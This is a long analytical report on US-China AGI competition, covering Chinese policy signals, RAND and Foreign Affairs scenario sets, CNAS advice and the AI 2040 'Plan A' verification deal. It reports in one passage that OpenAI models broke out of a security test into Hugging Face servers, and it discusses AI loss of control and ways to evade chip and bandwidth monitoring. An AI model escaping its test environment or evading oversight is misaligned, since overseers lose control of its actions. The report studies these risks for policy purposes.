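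Chinese companies support this strategy with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance") presents them as China's alternative to the closed American approach. They cost much less to use than closed American models of the same class, in some cases less than a tenth as much. A factory owner in a developing country can run one on her own servers, and no foreign government can cut off her access. Rhodium Group expects China to combine such models with its strengths in robots, wireless networks and devices, and so become the default supplier of industrial AI in much of the Global South.

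A country with this strategy loses little by coming second. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this means a smaller shared danger is enough to make mutual caution stable, just as it is when a country can steal the winner's AI model.

But Beijing may have settled on deployment because it lacks chips. Rhodium Group attributes the strategy largely to American export controls and says China has not given up on frontier AI. In July 2026 the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu told employees that AGI was still the goal. China might start racing as soon as it had more chips if the shortage is what holds it back, but not if it doesn't want to race. While the controls are in place, outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

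### Signs that Beijing's aims are changing

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to explore paths to AGI. Beijing used the same Chinese term in 2017, when it could simply mean general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so the term now seems to mean AGI. Still, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

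The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that China's party-state already considers AGI attainable and necessary. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. On this view, the focus on applications is part of a push for AGI.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion that China is racing to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but his company needs to attract customers and investors, which gives him a reason to make such claims. China's construction of computing centres is also weak evidence, because a government that only wanted cheap AI in its factories would build them too.

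Scientists who want AGI have some access to China's leadership. In April 2025 one of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, and many prominent Chinese researchers have similar ideas. They envision a model that predicts what will happen around a robot, then learns from the results of the robot's actions. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring such approaches.

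This loop is much slower than one in which software improves software, but it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage helped make the idea popular. If Beijing decided to race, it might therefore begin with robots, and foreign analysts watching for a giant training run could miss the start.

They could also miss work that resembles the American approach. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The following February, the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", which means AI improving itself without human help. Qian argues that automating research is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. China could therefore move towards an intelligence explosion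 without anyone in Beijing deciding to start one.

By November 2026 Chinese companies were openly discussing advanced AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). His impression is that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The difference matters because most arguments that AI would give a decisive military advantage depend on superintelligence, so a company that expects only AGI has less reason to fear coming second.

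The Chinese government's next choices may be better evidence of its aims than its plans are. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways it might handle a Chinese model comparable to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. The government might let the company release the model with little interference. It might give access first to ministries, then to trusted companies and only later to a limited public. Or it might keep the model inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. An open release would suggest that officials still see AI mainly as an industry. If they kept the model secret, China could be racing while foreigners were still unsure whether it was.

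### Beijing's warnings about loss of control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished this part 11 days later as a separate item, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

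Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign that policy has changed. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest concerns poor countries' lack of access to AI, and Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay recommends red lines and human control of AI but does not call for anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan would begin international cooperation with matters much less sensitive than data-centre inspections, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

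*Qiushi* had raised the subject before, after OpenAI models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote on the journal's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach and wanted faster governance, but rejected giving up AI.

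China's official statements on AI risk in the autumn were mixed. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers had described. A day later, a column in the same newspaper, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), reported that China had dismissed Silicon Valley's latest warnings as "fearmongering". But in October, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) noted that Beijing's own safety framework included a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

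If China's leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, they could become either more cautious or more eager to race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this belief would raise both the value of winning and the shared danger. Suppose a careful country has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates, and the difference between winning and losing doubles from 80 to 160 points. Accelerating alone is then worth 32 points instead of 16, so caution is stable only if the shared danger is above 32. An official who believed everything in the *Qiushi* essay might want either a treaty or for China to build the dangerous system first, under its own control.

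### How Chinese media retold AI 2027

Researchers searched Chinese platforms from 4 to 7 April 2025, in the first days after AI 2027 came out, and analysed nine items: a news article that ran on two large sites, a forum thread, two videos and five blog or social media posts. The news article's timeline of the scenario omitted everything about China. One of the videos was an interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander that stopped before they discussed the race with China, and two of the posts also left out the rivalry.

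The other items kept more of the scenario. One blogger called it science fiction and then retold it faithfully, including the theft of the model. Another described how the Chinese AI betrays its makers, though he referred to China by a nickname and may not live there. Many people on the forum objected to the role the scenario gave China, and some suspected that it was written to influence American policy.

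The forum thread had about 155,000 views, but most of the items reached few people, and the faithful science-fiction version had only 24 views after two weeks. People in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though one of its endings includes a coup against the Chinese government. The researchers suggested that this lack of censorship might mean Beijing did not yet treat competition over AGI as a security priority. But censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and few people were reading most of this material. A cautious writer, an editor or an official could have made the cuts in the news article, so the cuts are weak evidence of what China's leaders thought.

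### RAND's eight futures

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. The set doesn't depend on one view of Beijing's plans.

| Who develops AGI | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development stops |
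|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One clear leader | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues drafted the scenarios from earlier writing on the subject and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They looked for futures with very large effects, even if these were unlikely, so the four columns don't show how likely each outcome is. They also assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

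Centralisation depends partly on cost. If AGI takes an enormous number of chips, only a few companies or governments can build it, and export controls leave even fewer able to. If somebody finds a much cheaper method, many more can build it, and no single country can easily dominate.

In the first scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but China still falls behind in power because the United States and its allies restrict its supply of chips and put AGI to use faster. For this to happen, the allies must stay united, since the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain. People must also be able to control AGI, and it must earn enough to attract further investment.

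In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, and America loses its economic and military edge. The two compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. In The Corked Bottle, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction, according to RAND's newsletter, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing it stops after a war.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether being first matters. A fast follower might get most of the benefits, or might lack the compute to ever catch up. China's deployment strategy in effect relies on the first possibility.

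The table does not include China's intentions. In The New '90s, the United States leads and the others trail, which could happen either because China tried and failed or because it never tried. American officials would want to know which, because a country that had never tried could still start. CFG, a European think tank, likewise arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

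### Eight worlds and one policy

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, describes eight possible worlds by combining two answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether catching up with a breakthrough is hard or easy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser when Washington introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government.

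| World | How far AI goes | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Win or agree on restraint, perhaps through a national project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead and use it to improve safety |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up while strengthening defences |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a short lead to prepare |
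| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and adopt AI quickly |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Spread the benefits safely |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Get other countries to use American systems |
| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default |

Strict controls on chip exports to China are most valuable in World One, where superintelligence is coming, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and China cannot easily copy what it needs. In that world, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as enforcement allows.

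In World Three, the value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China can make good enough chips itself, the controls are essentially useless. If it catches up through theft, distillation or leaked methods, the controls can still delay China, since a country with a stolen model needs chips to run it.

In World Seven, AI progress levels off and China copies each advance quickly, so export controls do little to slow China down. The United States and China compete to supply everyone else. In extreme cases, the controls could even be harmful. For example, a country that had trouble buying American chips might choose a complete Chinese system instead.

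Two officials could agree about the effects of strict chip controls in every world and still disagree about the policy, because a small difference in the probabilities they assign can change the balance. In an example with invented scores, the controls gain 10 points in World One and 2 in World Three, but lose 3 in World Seven. An official who gives these worlds probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 percent should expect an average gain of 0.6 points. If another official moves 10 percentage points from World One to World Seven, the result is an average loss of 0.7 points.

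Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to test each policy in the world they find most likely, then protect against the worst of the others. In World One, AI reaches superintelligence, catching up is hard and China is racing. They would prepare for this world even if it is unlikely, because so much is at stake. If the three conditions were independent and had chances of 30, 40 and 50 percent, World One would have a 6 percent chance.

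They are not independent, however. Export controls make catching up harder, and whether Beijing races depends partly on how hard it thinks catching up will be. Sullivan and Feldman also expect that China would start racing almost at once if America reached superintelligence first, so Worlds Two and Four might last only until then.

The essay covers export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing, so it does not address how useful they would be if China were not. In that case, the controls might protect the American lead with little downside, or they might convince Beijing that advanced AI was important enough for a crash programme.

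### Preparing to steal AGI from China

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from a world where AGI exists or soon will. It defines AGI as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than RAND's definition sets. The paper examines China's aims through four lenses and finds a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

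CNAS does not think building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to use AGI for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. If AGI designed a better missile, for example, the country would still have to test the missile and build it in large numbers.

CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Some of these could hurt the country that develops AGI first. That country might lose power if its AGI escaped control or put so many people out of work that its politics became unstable, while a rival learned from its mistakes.

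The choices also change as AGI gets closer. CNAS considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. Officials might not know which phase they are in, because AGI could emerge gradually or out of sight.

CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise favoured much the same approach.

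CNAS also wants a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI. Washington could negotiate while planning to sabotage or steal China's AGI, since countries often negotiate with governments they spy on. But if Beijing discovered such plans, Chinese officials who wanted to race would have a much stronger case. If Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of their best models, Americans could download them instead of stealing them, though a government would probably stop its companies from publishing a model it thought could decide a war.

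## AI 2040: a verified agreement between the United States and China

CNAS recommends that Washington talk to Beijing about AGI while preparing to steal it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, instead recommends a deal that lets each government see nearly everything the other does with AI. In its scenario, the two governments agree to the deal in 2029, and it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

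*AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes good decisions, but it tries to predict realistically how other governments would behave, including cheating when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario therefore presents Washington's offer as a hope and Beijing's acceptance as something closer to a prediction. Many readers still had trouble telling the two apart, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

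The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

In AI 2040, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the deal follows in 2029, about a year before AI can do all the programming at a leading company. AI 2040 argues that a hidden Chinese project would be much more dangerous if the deal began later, during an intelligence explosion. But Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent the explosion. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.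 He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress.

### How the deal would work

The two governments begin by controlling new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories.

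They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors trace many of the others through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI 2040 estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Next, the owners move their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can inspect. Each country still regulates its own companies, so the agreement doesn't require a world regulator.

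The auditors must also find out what the chips are doing, because at first both countries stop training new models but let the existing ones serve customers. Racks of chips can serve customers almost independently, but to train a large model they have to keep exchanging enormous updates. Engineers could therefore remove the fast cables between racks and limit each rack to, say, 10 megabytes a second. At one byte per weight, an update for a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte, so sending it once would take more than a day.

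A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. Developers have trained one model, Covenant-72B, with updates compressed about 150-fold and exchanged once every 30 steps. If this also worked for a much larger model, with a trillion weights, the speed limit might slow training only about tenfold.

Auditors could add random checks. Devices on the cables would record what goes into and out of the racks, and a separate computer would rerun a sample to see whether approved software produces the same output. If it reruns one computation in 1,000, the auditors have a 63 percent chance of catching somebody who secretly runs 1,000 forbidden ones. If the person runs 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. The recordings could also let officials read much of what people say to AI.

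Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. For a $50 billion site, that percentage would come to $50 million to $500 million. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare, so work would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

In the early 2030s, companies resume training more capable models, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Most of the progress comes from adding chips rather than inventing new methods, partly because a hidden project could use new methods more easily than it could get more chips. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Superintelligence follows in 2040 if they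 solve it; otherwise the pause can continue.

If the deal failed, the growing stock of chips would make a new race very fast, so each side agrees to leave its new data centres exposed to attack. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If America broke the deal, China could stop the messages and destroy the sites in Mongolia, and America could do the same in Canada. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted threats of sabotage to prevent a race, but here both governments would agree on the targets in advance.

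### What China could do with hidden chips

Alexander reports that if inspectors find 98.5 percent of the chips, a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The main reason is that open research would have far more compute. At the start of 2029, the world in the scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips, roughly half of them used for AI research. In one branch, China cheats, and its hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, so open research has about 200 times as much compute.

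The project would also struggle to replace its chips while inspectors watched the factories. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed a decade would run out of working chips before it finished, unless it had spares.

The 1.5 percent may be a share of China's chips or of the world's, and the table shows how much the two readings differ. Alexander describes it as a share of China's. AI 2040 estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's chips without giving the United States clear evidence, if it began a year before the deal. By Forethought's account of the scenario, China has about 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal, which would be 16 million of the 200 million chips.

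| What China hides | Number of H100 equivalents | Share of China's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of China's chips | 240,000 | 1.5 percent |
| 5 percent of China's chips | 800,000 | 5 percent |
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips | 3 million | 19 percent |
| 5 percent of the world's chips | 10 million | 63 percent |

Under either reading, going from 1.5 to 5 percent gives the project 3.3 times as many chips. AI 2040 estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule holds for the work leading up to it, the project would move 2.3 times as fast and finish ten years of work in a little over four. If speed rose in proportion to compute, as the notes to AI 2027 assumed for hidden data centres, the same work would take three years. A project that began in 2029 could then finish before the open companies had reached the level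 of top human experts.

China could hardly hide 5 percent of the world's chips, or 3 million, because that would be most of its own. But 5 percent of China's chips is only 240,000, or 0.4 percent of the world's, which is well within the range AI 2040 considers possible. AI 2040 claims that a hidden project would need more than a decade, and that claim is much safer if it allows for 3 million hidden chips rather than only 240,000.

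America could cheat too, and it has about ten times as many chips as China. If each country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, America would have 2.4 million hidden chips and China 240,000. China therefore has at least as much reason as America to demand strict inspections.

The AI Futures Project gives China's covert effort less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and move fast enough. If each had a 30 percent chance, for example, the chance of both would be 9 percent. The group concludes that the covert effort would not be worth attempting.

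A reader of the project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, so China would gain by signing the deal and cheating even if its hidden project failed. But the deal itself slows America, so China would get this benefit without cheating, and could lose it if America discovered the project and withdrew. Cheating is worthwhile for China only if the hidden project offers enough additional benefit to justify that risk.

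Even a low chance of winning could make cheating worthwhile. Suppose winning is worth 100 points to China, the hidden project has an 8 percent chance of winning, and America has a 60 percent chance of catching it. Cheating is worthwhile if China would lose less than about 13 points by getting caught. A government that expected only a diplomatic protest might try it. It might also want the project as insurance, in case America was cheating or the deal collapsed for some other reason.

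### What would be left to steal

The deal requires "total research transparency." Companies must publish how they train their models and what research they are doing, while customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would let people learn which kinds of research are frightening and stop doing them.

Publication would make stealing algorithmic secrets largely pointless. In AI 2027, China's last spy inside OpenBrain passes on the plans for Agent-4, but under Plan A anyone could read such plans. Companies in other countries would catch up, and no company could keep a long lead just by having better methods.

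Model weights would stay secret, and stealing them could matter even more than before. *Executive summary*, by Hardlyworking1, quotes the reasoning that, without limits on development, AI in the scenario needs only two months to go from the level of top human experts to superintelligence. A covert project with a stolen expert-level model could therefore skip most of the work that was supposed to take it more than a decade, though it would still have far fewer chips than an open project.

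Alexander says the connections out of the guarded data centres would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Guards would also search people for storage devices. But such slow connections would make it hard to serve the public. A 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3 in AI 2027, would take 20 years to copy at 16 kilobytes a second, and that speed is enough for only a few written answers at a time. A site with millions of customers would have to send out far more data, and the auditors would need to check that none of it contained pieces of the model.

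Published research would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. Companies would have to publish even the methods that governments then banned, so a country that left the deal could start using all of them immediately. The authors hope that companies will do less research into new methods if competitors can copy the results. A commenter pointed out that the right to publish attracts researchers, so transparency might speed up research instead. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found this argument compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

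### Would both governments sign?

In the scenario, China agrees mainly because it is losing the AI race. America has better models and many more chips in 2029, so its lead will probably grow, and Beijing would rather have an enforced tie. Chinese leaders also worry about losing control of AI and about how quickly it is changing society. The American president refuses such an offer in AI 2027's race ending, but Plan A assumes a wiser president.

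China's leaders might not think they are losing, however. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, but notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity production and industrial robots, among other things. A confident, rising country might not accept some of the most intrusive inspections in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it failed to realise that a few months could be decisive, or if it caught up, though he added that America would then have more reason to sign. A deal would be easiest if each government feared it was falling behind.

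Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing would also make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would get American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

The scenario's bargain is unequal. America's share of the world's compute falls from about 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. If each government cares only about its share and the chance of surviving to use it, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe under the deal reduces America's expected share to about 30 percent. America would then prefer the deal to racing with an 80 percent share only if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 63 percent. China would prefer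 the deal whatever the danger of racing, because its expected share would be 17 percent, more than the 8 percent it had before.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including that China's share could rise without a deal, as the AI Futures Project expects if the race lasts into the 2030s. Americans could also be much richer in a safer world, even with a smaller share of the chips. But the calculation shows why an American president would need to be very worried about AI before accepting these terms, while a Chinese leader might need only to believe that America was ahead.

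Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no terms both countries can agree to if China demands equality and America insists on staying ahead. But he thinks a deal could benefit both so much that they would find a way, and notes that peace treaties often include concessions that had seemed impossible. The leaders who make the decision would also have to benefit, though. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan would make ordinary Chinese people richer but reduce their leaders' power over them. Another replied that those leaders could lose their power or even their lives if America won the race.

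American AI companies are another obstacle. Their leaders stand to gain enormous power without a deal, and AI 2040 predicts that they will oppose it strongly and find reasons why their own plans would be better for America. The scenario includes little about how a president would overcome this opposition.

Even if both governments signed, they would still have to agree on what was dangerous. In 2031 in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it, because a model that learns new skills after release could make earlier safety tests worthless. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

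*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed arrangements for destroying data centres but no procedure for settling a dispute like this one. A government might hesitate to expose much of its economy to a rival without knowing how the two sides would resolve disagreements. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even muddling through in this way would be an improvement on the current situation. In his interview he compared the arrangement to the alliance of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But those allies agreed on who the enemy was, whereas the two governments under Plan A might disagree about whether a new kind of AI was a threat.

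### If the deal collapsed

Agreements of this kind often end early. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023, three years before it expired. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years. AI 2040 therefore proposes using the time to make progress on alignment rather than just waiting.

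Davidson thinks that if the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if there had never been one. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate of how compute affects speed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Many more countries and companies would also have the chips and methods to start one.

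The threat of destroying the new data centres is supposed to deter cheating, but the country that was cheated might not carry it out. If America cheated in 2040 and China destroyed the American sites, China would lose its own, and both countries would fall back on the chips they stored before the deal. America would then have ten times as much compute as China instead of less than twice as much. It might also have copied its newest model to a safe place before the attack. China could do better by joining the race, and if American leaders expected that, the threat would not deter them. America could more easily punish a Chinese violation, because losing the new sites would restore its old advantage.

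The destruction would have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson doubts that leaders would destroy them all, especially if new presidents were less afraid of AI than those who signed the deal. A few days of hesitation might let the cheater win.

Davidson suggests programming very reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy. He leans instead towards limiting chips from the start and improving methods slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too restrictive, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawback is that better methods leak to hidden projects much more easily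 than chips do. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2040, argues that building the data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

### Fighting China, shutting down and MIRI's draft

AI 2040 also considers what the United States could do without such a deal. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage China's AI projects to slow them down and gain time for safety work at home. This would not require China's consent, and it could preserve the American lead that Plan A gives up.

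It would probably also gain much less time. In AI 2027, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's research by 10 percent in August 2027. A year of attacks at that level would lengthen America's lead by little more than a month. America would probably have to cut off China's chips or bomb its data centres to gain several years, with the risk of war that critics of preventive sabotage describe.

Plan S would stop the development of more capable AI altogether. AI 2040 recommends it to anyone who expects a deal to last and thinks that building more capable AIs early in the deal would be dangerous or do little for safety. Its authors are sympathetic to Plan S but prefer Plan A because they think a shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. In the versions of Plan S they consider best, countries stop for several years, agree on a safe way forward and then resume.

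One commenter proposed making a shutdown harder to reverse by destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more in that case. By 2040 it might be only a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else would have comparable AI to help defend against it.

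MIRI had already published a full draft of a stricter international agreement in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, and sets no target date. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. Plan A instead allows models to improve until the mid-2030s, and makes research public unless governments ban a particular method.

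MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. MIRI also sees some risk that governments would abuse their new powers, though less than if AI development continued on its present course. China might find the agreement attractive because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but the United States would give up its lead without the rapid economic growth that Plan A promises in return.

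If MIRI's agreement collapsed after ten years, the next race would probably start with far fewer chips and fewer published methods for cheaters to use than under Plan A. But the agreement might have to last several decades, which would give a hidden project all that time to catch up with models that were no longer improving.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then push ahead. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development instead. To do that, they would have to stop improving AIs that were making their economies grow rapidly.

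## How the assumptions compare with events up to December 2026

Some dates in the older scenarios have passed, but Plan A's deal is not due until 2029. The table covers dated forecasts from AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's essays, since the games and exercises contained no predictions for 2026.

| Forecast | Expected date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Roughly right |
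| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Uncertain |
| China nationalises its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China steals a leading American model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| America launches cyberattacks on China's AI project | Soon after the theft | Not yet due |
| The US government has an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in AI was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent. If every event in the scenario happened at 75 percent of the original pace, China would nationalise its research around December 2026 and steal the weights around September 2027. Political decisions needn't slip at the same rate as technology, but March 2027 would be too early to conclude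 that the theft won't happen.

### Theft and distillation

No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading American model, although insiders told Harris and Harris that this happened regularly. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no theft occurred, because a company might not notice a theft or might not announce it. For example, a reader who had expected a 30 percent chance of a theft by now, and a 30 percent chance that any theft would become public, should lower the first figure only to about 23 percent after hearing of none.

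In the best-documented theft of secrets, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly involved with two Chinese companies, according to the US Justice Department. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that a Chinese agency had sent him. The files were more about the machines Google uses to train its models than about its training methods.

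American companies and officials complain much more about distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told members of Congress that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, using more than 25,000 accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make, so a company has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts to find the copying.

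In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation. It added StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the list and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. It says the companies share premium subscriptions among developers, switch routes automatically when blocked, and buy access through resellers who hide the customer's location. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but they do not claim that it gave the orders.

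*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese industry expert, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian also points out that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees and uses it on its own models, but it accuses competitors of using false accounts to reach a service closed to them. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts, because most of the evidence is in the American companies' own records.

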